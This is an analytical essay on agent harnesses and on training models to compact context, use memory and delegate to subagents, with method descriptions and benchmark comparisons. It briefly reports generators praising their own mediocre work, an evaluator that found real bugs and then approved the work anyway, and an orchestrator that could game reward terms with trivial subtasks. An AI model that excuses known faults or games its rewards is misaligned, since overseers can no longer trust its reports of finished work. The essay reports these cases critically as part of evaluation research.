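Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate copy of Claude was lenient too, but he found it easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. Early versions of the evaluator found real bugs and then justified approving the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. He was using an engineer's knowledge, through the harness, to correct a weakness that Claude's training had left.

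He compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input, but the harness's game worked, although he got stuck behind a wall he couldn't jump over.

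The harness clearly helped with this request, but this was a demonstration on one prompt, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness run also took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much as the single agent's. A fairer test would have given the single agent $200 as well, perhaps for about 20 separate attempts with the best one kept. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harness's design and how much from the extra spending.

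The table sets the parts that Rajasekaran removed for newer models, mentioned earlier, beside those he kept:

| Part | What it was for | What happened with a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Stop the model wrapping up early as its window filled | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Divide the work into pieces the model could handle coherently | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Turn a short request into an ambitious specification | Kept, because the generator attempted too little without it |
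| Evaluator | Find faults that the generator missed or excused | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

The first two parts helped Claude stay coherent. Claude still needed the planner and evaluator to help decide what to attempt and whether the work was finished. This evidence suggests that Claude could now do some of the work of keeping a run going by itself, but less of the work of deciding when to end it.

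A run with Opus 4.6 illustrates the second problem. Rajasekaran asked for a music production program, and the revised harness worked for about four hours at a cost of $124. When the generator handed over its first version, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. After another round of work, the button for recording audio still recorded nothing. Without the evaluator, the run would have ended with these features missing. (The lower cost doesn't show that the newer model needed less help, since the application was different too.)

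First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* treats the March post as an admission that the harness "is often the real system". The game maker example supports that reading. The deletions from the harness weaken it, because Anthropic's new model weights made carefully designed parts redundant within months.

Rajasekaran's work on web design also shows that a harness can lengthen a run without steadily improving the result. The generator revised a page 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism, and full runs took up to four hours. Later versions were generally better, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one.

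Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes another way to lengthen runs, used in a service that hosts agents for customers. The service logs everything that happens in a run and stores the log outside both the context window and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The harness can also retrieve earlier events whose details were left out of a summary.

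In the same account, a better model led to a more elaborate system. Earlier versions of Claude couldn't manage several working environments at once, so Anthropic put the whole agent in a single container. Newer models could choose between environments, but the single container limited them, so Anthropic rebuilt the service to connect one agent to many environments.

Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on whether Opus 4.5 still had its predecessor's tendency to stop early. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the tendency was gone, while Rajasekaran wrote that the new model had "largely removed" it. Neither gives a rate, which an operator would need when deciding whether to delete the resets, because even an uncommon failure matters over many long runs.

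### Compaction and memory as services

Outside operators can now get much of this machinery from the developers. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software package for building agents, includes the Claude Code program, so a company can run the same loop in its own application. The company chooses the tools and permissions, and can cap the number of turns or total spending, including the cost of subagents.

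Managed Agents, the hosted service, also runs the harness on Anthropic's infrastructure. Its memory feature entered public testing in April 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents*. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and edits the stored memories for future agents to use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) says the aim is to spot recurring mistakes. Any improvement comes from the edited memories, and the model's weights stay the same.

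Operators who want to keep their own harness can use compaction separately. OpenAI added its version to the API soon after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; on 12 December 2025, the programmer seratch (2025) called it "newly added" in a proposed change to OpenAI's agent software. Anthropic released its version with Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to an announcement reposted in API Evangelist's *Claude Opus 4.6 and the compaction API* (2026). Anthropic advertised "effectively infinite conversations", a claim about run length. Amazon also offers Claude's compaction to its cloud customers, according to AWS's *Compaction*.

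The two developers give operators different amounts of control. With OpenAI's service, an operator can set a token threshold at which compaction starts or request it directly. Either way, the service returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning into the next window. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so the operator can't check whether it still contains an important instruction.

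Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes summarising at a threshold or on direct request, and explains how operators can write their own summariser. An operator who requests summaries directly can replace Anthropic's summary instructions, keep recent turns word for word, and let the agent continue while Claude writes the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler service that deletes old tool results according to set rules.

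These services weaken the product claim, since an outside operator no longer needs Codex or Claude Code to get compaction from the model's developer. They also make operators more dependent on that developer. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, complained of "platform lock-in" for anyone who relies on the encrypted item and discards the original conversation. An operator can limit this dependence by keeping the full transcript, which another company's model could summarise. That requires storage and another summarisation, and it doesn't recover any reasoning that OpenAI never showed the operator.

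The services also complicate any test of a native advantage. Suppose OpenAI trained a model to continue from the same kind of encrypted item that its API returns. An outside harness that used the API would get most of the benefit of that training, while one that wrote its own summaries might not. Comparing Codex with the second harness could show a large advantage for Codex, even though the operator could remove that advantage by changing how the harness compacts.

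### What the developers leave out

The developers' documents are strong evidence about how the harnesses work. Customers write software that depends on these descriptions, and many would notice if Claude Code didn't compact or an API didn't return a summary. The documents are weaker evidence about results, because the companies chose the examples, ran most of the tests themselves and had products to sell. METR has since tested Claude Code and Codex independently.

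The documents are least informative about training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many harnesses it used to train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, how many training runs spanned more than one context window, or whether the reward for finishing a task also shaped the summaries written along the way. Anthropic attributes the changes in its harnesses to better models but doesn't explain which training improved the models.

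"Natively trained" could mean that the model learned to write better summaries, to work from the summaries it receives, or both. Learning to write better summaries would help in any harness that has the model write them, but learning to use OpenAI's summaries might not help much if an operator writes summaries in another form.

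## Experiments that train models to compact their own context

Unlike OpenAI, several groups have described step by step how they trained models to compact their own context, and some have compared the result with ordinary training of the same model.

Ordinary agentic reinforcement learning can't teach a model to compact its context. If the agent fills its context window before it finishes, the run ends and usually gets no reward, so the model gets no practice at writing summaries or at tasks that need more than one window. If the harness also compacts the context during training, the run can continue, and the final reward can teach the model which summaries helped.

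### One reward for actions and summaries

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SUPO, an early method of this kind. The harness measures the length of the context after every step. Once the length passes 95% of the working window, the harness prompts the model for a summary and resets the context to the original task plus that summary. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on steps or summaries. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

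A run with I summaries splits into I + 1 segments. Each segment after the first starts from the task and the previous summary, and each segment except the last ends with a new summary. Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, is a sum over these segments:

∇J = E[R · Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)].

Here R is the final reward, i indexes the segments, and t indexes the model's outputs within a segment. The model π produced output aₜ given context cₜ. The outputs include the summaries, so training makes a summary that leads to success more likely, just as it does a useful tool call. Existing training software can treat each segment as a separate short run.

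SUPO has the model attempt each task eight times and gives each attempt credit according to how it compares with the others. Every token in an attempt, including those in its summaries, gets the same credit. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each token in those two gets about +1.7, and each token in the six failures gets about −0.6.

SUPO ignores runs that reach a limit without an answer. If it counted them as failures, training would discourage long runs, including those with good summaries. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, counting these runs as failures cut the final score from 53% to 44% and the average number of tool calls from 19.2 to 10.7.

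Ordinary training raised a model's score on the same benchmark from 28% to 39%, while SUPO raised it from 31% to 53%. The test had only 100 questions, though, and some of SUPO's gain may come from having more room to search, since its agent could use three windows of 64,000 tokens while the other had one. On CodeGym, a set of puzzles that agents solve through many function calls, Lu and colleagues gave both agents the same total number of tokens. An agent with eight windows of 4,000 tokens scored 47.7%, and one with a single window of 32,000 scored 44.5%. The difference is four problems out of 128, so it is safer to conclude that the agent did about as well with a window one-eighth the size.

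Sample summaries suggest that training taught the agent to record where to resume a task. In one CodeGym puzzle, the agent had to compare pairs of students' heights and count the pairs that met a condition. Before training, its summary gave the count so far but not which pairs it had already compared. After training, the summary gave the count and the next pair to compare.

The model could also use more summaries at test time than it had in training. Raising the limit improved its search score by up to 7 points. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, also reports gains from exceeding the training limit.

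### Composer's summaries

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, used a similar method for its Composer models. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, and trained it in the harness that Cursor's customers use. Cursor thus took the option described earlier for firms that don't build their own base models.

In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the harness inserts a request for a summary when the context reaches a fixed length. The model reasons about what to keep, then writes the summary. The harness adds the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries, and the model continues from this shorter context. As in SUPO, the final reward applies to every token the model wrote.

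Cassano and Rush compared the trained model's summaries with those produced by a prompt that Cursor had carefully tuned. That prompt ran to thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush report that the trained model halved the error caused by compaction, whether the harness compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

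This suggests that training can replace much of what engineers write in a summary prompt. But the company that sells the model produced the result, using an internal benchmark built from its own engineers' work. Cassano and Rush also describe an early version of Composer that got the video game Doom running on an emulated processor in 170 turns, compressing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. They chose that example, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds at such tasks.

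### How CompactionRL works

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give the most useful evidence on how much this training adds. The researchers are from Tsinghua University, and three of them did the work as interns at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Their method has four steps:

1. The harness checks how much of the context budget remains. It starts compaction when C − |hₜ| < T, where C is the budget, |hₜ| is the length of the history at step t, and T is a threshold. With a budget of 80,000 tokens and a threshold of 10,240, compaction starts at about 70,000.
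2. The harness adds a fixed instruction that repeats the task and lists what to cover, such as files changed, errors and pending work. The model then writes the summary.
3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns, which it keeps word for word. A turn is one response from the model together with the result of its tool calls.
4. The agent continues, with at most three compactions in a run. At the end, the task's tests decide the reward, which applies to the actions and the summaries alike.

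Li and colleagues don't give a separate reward for a good summary, because they reason that a hand-made measure of quality might not reflect which details the agent will need later.

CompactionRL differs from SUPO in how it divides the credit. SUPO gives every token in a run the same credit. Li and colleagues train a second network, called a critic, to predict the outcome from the current context. A token gets more credit if the prediction improves after it, or if the run ends better than the critic expected. The standard formula for this is

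Aᵢ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δᵢ₊ₗ,

where δᵢ₊ₗ is the surprise l tokens after token i: the reward received there plus the change in the critic's prediction. The factor γλ, slightly below 1, makes distant surprises count for less.

Compaction causes a problem here because the training software processes each segment separately. A naive implementation puts the final reward at the end of every segment. Early steps then get too much credit, because the last action before the first compaction looks as if it came just before the final success, even if the agent did thousands of tokens of work in between.

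The correction is to multiply the credit within segment s by a further factor:

Âₛ,ᵢ = (γλ)^N₍>ₛ₎ · Aₛ,ᵢ.

N₍>ₛ₎ is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment, so the final reward now counts for less the more tokens separate it from the segment. For a response of 20,000 tokens, the researchers' settings give γλ = 1 − 1/30,000. If the model wrote another 15,000 tokens after a segment, the factor is about 0.61, and the segment gets about 39% less credit than in the naive version.

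Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is approximate. It shrinks all the credit in an early segment, including credit for surprises that came immediately after an action. An exact calculation would pass information back from later segments to earlier ones, which would prevent the software from processing segments in parallel. Even so, removing the correction lowered the larger model's score from 66.4% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 26.2% to 22.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

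Li and colleagues also average over tokens rather than segments during training, and this choice mattered more. Summaries are much shorter than the stretches of work between them, so averaging over segments would give each summary token far more weight than a token of ordinary work. Without token averaging, the two scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, almost exactly where the model had started.

### How much training for compaction adds

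Before training anything, Li and colleagues tested how much the summaries matter. GLM-4.7-Flash did all the coding, while one of three models wrote the summaries:

| Model that wrote the summaries | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash itself | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% |

The coding model's weights never changed, so the 6.5-point range, equal to 13 of the 200 test tasks, comes from the summaries. A better summariser might help by identifying the cause of a bug as it writes, as well as by preserving context.

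With the best summariser writing its summaries, GLM-4.7-Flash scored within half a point of the 56.0% it later reached through CompactionRL. An outside operator could make the same change in any harness that lets a different model write the summary. On this benchmark, changing the harness therefore improved long runs almost as much as training did.

The main experiment used GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on runs by a newer GLM model. In the table, "ordinary reinforcement learning" means training in a single context window, without compaction.

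| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified, compaction off | SWE-bench Verified, compaction on | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compaction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, starting model | 47.3% | 50.5% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 48.2% | 12.4% |
| Compaction in training, summaries not rewarded | – | 54.5% | 12.4% |
| Full CompactionRL | – | 56.0% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, starting model | 57.8% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
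| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Compaction in training, summaries not rewarded | – | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Full CompactionRL | 59.1% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

With compaction on, GLM-4.5-Air trained with full CompactionRL scored 6.6 points higher than the starting model on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These headline gains include the benefit of doing any reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline is the model that had ordinary reinforcement learning and met compaction only at test time. CompactionRL scored 3.9 and 2.6 points higher than that model, so roughly half of the headline improvement came from training with compaction.

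Training with compaction made a bigger difference for the smaller model. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved GLM-4.7-Flash in a single window, but turning compaction on lowered the trained model's score from 52.5% to 48.2%, below the starting model's score with compaction. CompactionRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 7.8 points on both benchmarks. Ordinary training had apparently fitted the smaller model to working with its full history, so it performed worse when the harness replaced that history with a summary.

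OpenAI's phrase "natively trained" covers two skills, writing summaries and working from them, and the rows in which summaries earned no reward help to separate the two. In those runs the model practised continuing from summaries, but the reward did not shape how it wrote them. That practice alone produced half of GLM-4.5-Air's 3.9-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and most of GLM-4.7-Flash's 7.8-point gain. It produced no gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scores improved only when the reward also covered the summaries. Both skills seem to matter, to degrees that vary by task.

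GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench results also include the four scores needed for the test proposed earlier for OpenAI's model. Turning on compaction added 4.2 points after ordinary training and 7.3 points after CompactionRL, an interaction of +3.1 points. With compaction off, the two trained models were less than a point apart, so CompactionRL mainly improved how the model used compaction. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the gains don't consistently carry over to work in a single window.

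These differences are small for a test of 200 tasks. A gain of 3.9 points is about eight tasks, and an interaction of 3.1 points could easily be chance. The researchers ran each evaluation three times, which reduces the noise from random variation between runs but not from the choice of tasks. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave similar results.

SWE-bench Verified is also a weak test of long runs. When Li and colleagues compared an agent trained with CompactionRL to one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, only 79 of the 200 tasks led either agent to compact its context. The CompactionRL agent's advantage was larger on the tasks where both compacted, which is where the training should matter. It succeeded on 38% of those tasks, and the other agent succeeded on 29%.

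In one of these tasks, the ordinarily trained model's summary listed a database failure as the current test result, although a later run had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. Claude Opus 5 graded the summaries from 0 to 5, giving CompactionRL's an average of 3.52 and the other model's 3.30. The improvement is modest, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero.

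On SWE-bench Verified, trained compaction did about as well as a window twice as long. With ordinary training and a window of 160,000 tokens, GLM-4.5-Air scored 64.0%, compared with 66.4% for CompactionRL in an 80,000-token window. But CompactionRL could compact three times, so its agent could use up to 320,000 tokens in total. When the researchers allowed it only one compaction, which made the totals equal, it scored 65.3%.

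Z.AI has since used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GLM-5.2 is a large model that its developer trained for compaction, but the method used for GLM-5.2 is public. Li and colleagues don't report how much CompactionRL contributed to the model.

### RECAP and the value of unchanged behaviour

A reward at the end of a long run gives only vague feedback about a summary. The agent may fail because the summary left something out, or because of an unrelated mistake a hundred steps later. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) proposes a more direct signal, based on the idea that after a good summary the agent should behave as it would have with the full history.

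They measure the difference in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let h be the full history, h̃ the compacted version, and xⱼ the tokens the agent writes after compaction. The distortion that summary m causes is

D(m) = E[Σⱼ KL(π(· | h̃, x₍<ⱼ₎) ‖ π(· | h, x₍<ⱼ₎))].

For each token up to the next compaction or the end of the run, the sum compares what the model would write given the summary with what it would write given the full history.

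In an invented example with only two possible actions, a model with the full history would run the tests with probability 0.9 and edit the file again with probability 0.1. If the summary doesn't mention that the edit is finished, the probabilities might become 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence of 0.51. If it does, they might be 0.85 and 0.15, a divergence of only 0.01.

Training maximises the task reward minus λ times the distortion, where λ (unrelated to the λ in CompactionRL) sets how much the distortion counts. The model can reduce the distortion by writing better summaries, which earn a reward for causing less of it. It can also learn to act on a summary as it would on the full history, taught by a copy of itself that still sees that history. Neither method needs extra runs, since the training software already has the full history.

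Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in a window of 32,000 tokens:

| Training, with compaction on | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Task reward and reward for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Task reward and teaching of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Full RECAP | 62.8% | 51.1% |

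RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than a baseline trained on the task reward alone. The baseline shared credit in the same way as SUPO. Rewarding the summaries without also training the actions that followed them helped little and lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score. This fits the CompactionRL results, where learning to continue from a summary also accounted for much of the gain.

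The search test had only 150 questions, so 4.6 points is about seven questions. The coding test used all 500 tasks, but the score was sensitive to λ. RECAP scored 51.1% with the value that the researchers chose on separate tasks, but 46.3% and 46.5% with two of the other three values they tried, slightly below the score from training on the task reward alone. Jiang and colleagues have so far tested the method on only one small model.

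The trained model scored between 60% and 63% on BrowseComp-Plus with context windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, although it had trained only at 32,000. A model trained on the task reward in a 128,000-token window, without compaction, did well at that size but much worse in short windows that forced it to compact. GLM-4.7-Flash showed the same pattern, so a model trained only with its full history may do poorly in a harness that compacts often.

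A weakness of RECAP is that it treats the full history as the ideal. If the full history would have led the agent to repeat a failed fix, a summary that preserves this behaviour scores well. The task reward should partly counteract this. The assumption was reasonable for Qwen3.5-4B, which did better with its full history than with compaction both before and after training. GLM-4.5-Air did about equally well with either before training.

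### Learning when to compact

In all the methods so far, the harness decides when to compact by counting tokens, so it may interrupt the agent halfway through an investigation or leave it with pages of stale search results because the context still has room. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model decide, by offering compaction as a tool that the model can call at any time.

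Before this training, Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely called the tool, even with instructions on when to use it. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, monitor its work and correct its mistakes before they took effect. Some corrections changed when the model compacted its context, and others fixed the summary or the actions that followed. After training on 1,052 of these corrected examples, the model chose to compact on 44% of tasks. Reinforcement learning on task success then raised this to 59%, and fewer summaries left out the next step.

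On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 30.4% before training to 39.6% after. Much of this gain probably didn't come from compaction. When Zhang and colleagues made the harness ignore the trained model's calls to compact, the score dropped by only 1.9 points with a budget of $4 per task. With a budget of $0.10, it dropped by 19.9 points, because a shorter context is cheaper to process and lets the agent do more within the budget. The paper also doesn't compare AutoCompact with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model, and the CompactionRL results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning could explain part of the gain.

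Their study provides an outside test of CompactionRL. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, with compaction forced at 16,000 tokens, CompactionRL scored 32.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.8% for untrained compaction. The gain was smaller on SWE-PolyBench Verified, at 19.8% compared with 18.6%. Both gains agree in direction with the original results, although researchers have little incentive to get the best out of a method that competes with their own.

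### What moved into the weights and what stayed in code

In each of these experiments, the model learned to write summaries and continue from them, and those skills are now in its weights. The table lists what the harness still did.

| Method | What starts compaction | What the harness keeps beside the summary | Most compactions in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO | Context reaches 95% of the window | Original task | 7 for puzzles, 2 for searches |
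| Composer | Context reaches a fixed length | State of the plan, remaining tasks, count of earlier summaries | Not given |
| CompactionRL | Fewer than 10,240 tokens remain | System prompt and last two turns | 3 |
| RECAP | Context reaches a fixed length | Original task and last turn | 3 |
| AutoCompact | The model asks, or the context reaches a limit | Original task and recent turns | Not given |

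Training can shift work from the harness to the model. AutoCompact's model learned to make most of the decisions about when to compact, though the harness kept a length limit as a fallback. Composer learned most of what the summary template had specified, so the prompt could be cut to a one-line request. Training also made some of the harness code less important. When Li and colleagues stopped keeping the last two turns, GLM-4.5-Air's score fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%, presumably because its summaries already covered what it needed.

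These results support the claim that the judgement involved in compaction comes from the model's weights. The harness still sets how many times a run may compact, and that limit strongly affects how long an agent can work. For GLM-4.5-Air trained with CompactionRL, cutting the limit from three compactions to none lowered the SWE-bench score by 7.3 points. Whoever runs the harness can make that change without changing the weights.

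## Experiments that train memory use and delegation to subagents

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to use persistent memory and subagents, the other two ways to work around a full context window. The model again learns to make the decisions, while ordinary software stores the memories and starts the subagents. These experiments are harder to interpret than the ones on compaction, because delegating often increases the total work an agent does, which can raise its score even if the model has learned nothing.

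### A memory with an index

When a model summarizes its context, it loses whatever the summary leaves out. In *Memex(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model shorten its context while keeping the original text elsewhere. They gave Qwen3-30B one tool for writing to memory and another for reading from it.

To save to memory, the model gives the harness a short summary and a set of text blocks, each labeled with an index. The harness stores the blocks in a database and clears everything from the context except the system prompt, the task and the summary. The summary describes the current state of the work and lists each index with a line on what its block contains. The model can write a block itself, or quote the beginning, middle and end of a passage in its context and have the harness copy the passage word for word.

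To read a stored block, the model gives its index, and the harness adds the exact block to the context. In one example, an agent fixing a bug in a mathematics library had used about 5,400 tokens on six tool calls. It replaced them with a summary of about 300 tokens and six indices, including one for the faulty code and one for a script that reproduced the bug.

The harness reports the size of the context at every step and warns the model when it passes 8,000 tokens, but the model decides when to write. The reward for a run is

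R = R_task − P_context − P_redundancy − P_format.

Each penalty lies between 0 and 1. P_context grows with the number of tokens over the threshold. If the context was 12,000 tokens, 4,000 over the threshold, for 10 steps of a 50-step run, the penalty would be (10 × 4,000)/(50 × 8,000) = 0.1. P_redundancy is the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier call when nothing has changed in between, and P_format is the share with faulty syntax.

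Training rewards the decision to write a block much as SUPO does, by sharing credit across every segment of the run. A block stored at step 10 that lets the agent finish at step 60 therefore earns credit, but so does a useless block stored in the same run, and training can distinguish the two only over many runs. The redundancy penalty adds a more direct incentive to store results, because an agent loses reward if it repeats a search but can read back a stored result without penalty.

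With the same memory tools, the model succeeded on 24.2% of tasks before reinforcement learning and 85.6% after. After training, it wrote to memory about 3 times per task instead of 6.5 and read from it 6 or 7 times instead of once.

Wang and colleagues took the tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, which they changed to make memory essential. The agent could look round the room only once, and the harness cut every summary to 300 tokens, so the agent had to store the exact names of locations in the database. The 3,553 training tasks also taught the model to play the game. Wang and colleagues did not train a second model on the game without the memory tools, so it is unclear how much of the 61-point gain came from better use of memory.

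A larger context doesn't explain the gain, because the average peak context per run fell from 16,934 tokens to 9,634. But Wang and colleagues don't compare the total number of tokens or steps, so the experiment only partly controls for extra computation.

They also prove that the working context can stay small however long the run gets. If the summary has at most s tokens and the agent reads at most B blocks of L tokens at each step, the context never exceeds s + B·L. A 300-token summary and three 1,000-token blocks give a limit of 3,300 tokens. The proof assumes that a summary of fixed length can always point to the right blocks. In the experiment, however, the model was instructed to copy every earlier index into each new summary. If each entry takes 20 tokens, a 300-token summary has room for only 15 entries, so an agent on a much longer run would have to merge old entries or lose track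 of some.

### Branching within one model

Context-Folding, introduced in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is intermediate between compaction and subagents. A model can open a branch for a subtask, work there, and return with a message about the result. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps only the message. Unlike a typical subagent, the branch starts with the main thread's context, and the main thread waits until the branch returns.

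The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They found that this reward alone taught poor habits. The model ran long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. They therefore added penalties, written Q, for particular tokens:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch.
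- −0.2 for every token in a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by another model, GPT-5-nano.
- −1 for tokens in a turn with a failed tool call.

A token's credit is then

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task, and clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If four of eight attempts succeed, an ordinary token in a successful run gets +1. A token in a straying branch of that run gets +0.6, and one in an overfull main thread gets −1, the same as a token in a failed run. The penalties change nothing in failed runs, where R is already 0. Training thus encourages the model to repeat its successful runs without the parts that wasted context.

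The penalties changed how the model used its branches. On BrowseComp-Plus, reinforcement learning without the penalties lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and fewer runs finished within the limit. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens and the share of runs that finished rose from 81% to 94%.

The table shows the scores on BrowseComp-Plus. The agents that summarised or branched used 32,000-token windows and had the same limit on total tokens as the agent with a single 327,000-token window.

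| Agent | Before training | After training | Tool calls per question after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window of 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 5.5 |
| One window of 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 10.2 |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 18.0 |
| Branches, no penalties | 42.0% | 56.7% | 16.0 |
| Branches, with penalties | 42.0% | 62.0% | 19.2 |

Before training, an agent with the branching tools did worse than one with a large context window. After training with the penalties, it did better, so the software alone can't explain the result. But training improved the branching agent by 20 points and the agent with one small window by 16, so the size of the branching agent's gain is weaker evidence of learned delegation than it looks.

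Under the same token limit, the trained branching agent made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent with the large window, so some of its 8-point lead may come from the extra searching. The comparison with the summarising agent is better evidence for branching, because with the same kind of training and no penalties, the branching agent made fewer calls and still scored 4 points higher. That lead amounts to only six of the 150 questions. Adding the penalties raised the branching agent's score by another 5.3 points and its tool calls by about three per question.

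Some of this extra work resulted from training. The harness allowed the model the same number of tokens before and after training, but on the hardest questions training raised its output from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000. The model had learned to keep searching, which long runs require. When Sun and colleagues combined 50 questions into one task and removed the limit on branches, the model opened 32.6 branches on average, although it had trained with at most 10.

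On SWE-bench Verified, the branching agent's advantage over the large window shrank to three tasks out of 500 (58.0% compared with 57.4%), but it reached about the same score with a window a tenth of the size.

According to a later paper, *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), this kind of training is difficult because a model that learns to write different summaries also changes what it will see in later steps, so the conditions it is learning from keep shifting. The paper's method calculates training signals separately for summaries and other actions. It also rewards consistency between the model's behaviour with the shortened context and with the full one, an idea close to RECAP's.

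### Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator

Unlike these branches, most subagents run in parallel. Developers' products such as Claude Code include them, but the main public account of training a model to direct them is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls it the most openly documented industrial case in its collection. The survey also covers OpenAI's Codex, which can run agents in parallel, but does not claim that OpenAI has disclosed training a model to do so.

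In Moonshot's Agent Swarm system, an orchestrator agent can create subagents, choose their specialities and give each a subtask. It uses their results to continue the task or write the final answer.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their output like the result of any other tool call. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach improves. Moonshot froze the subagents because a final answer can be correct even if some of them did badly, or wrong even if some did well. With the subagents fixed, any improvement had to come from the orchestrator's decisions about when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the answers.

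The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system completed the whole task. No separate term rewards merging results, so the orchestrator learns to merge them from r_perf, which falls when the answer is badly combined.

Of the other two terms, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. This counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where an orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself early in training. But an orchestrator could then collect reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. It might still exploit both terms by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the orchestrator is rewarded only for the result of the whole task.

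Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps instead of its total steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

The number of critical steps at each stage t is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 38 steps. The stage then uses 39 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps of work evenly among the three, the stage uses only 21. The limit therefore favours an even division of work, but it does little to discourage needless delegation, since adding a fourth subagent with a pointless 15-step task would leave the total at 21.

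The training tasks included broad web searches, long-document analysis and large batches of downloads, which one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts never told the model to delegate. During training, the model became more accurate and ran more subagents in parallel.

Moonshot compared the finished system with K2.5 working as a single agent. WideSearch, the second benchmark in the table, measures how completely and accurately agents collect many items from the web.

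| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | +17.8 points |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | +6.3 points |
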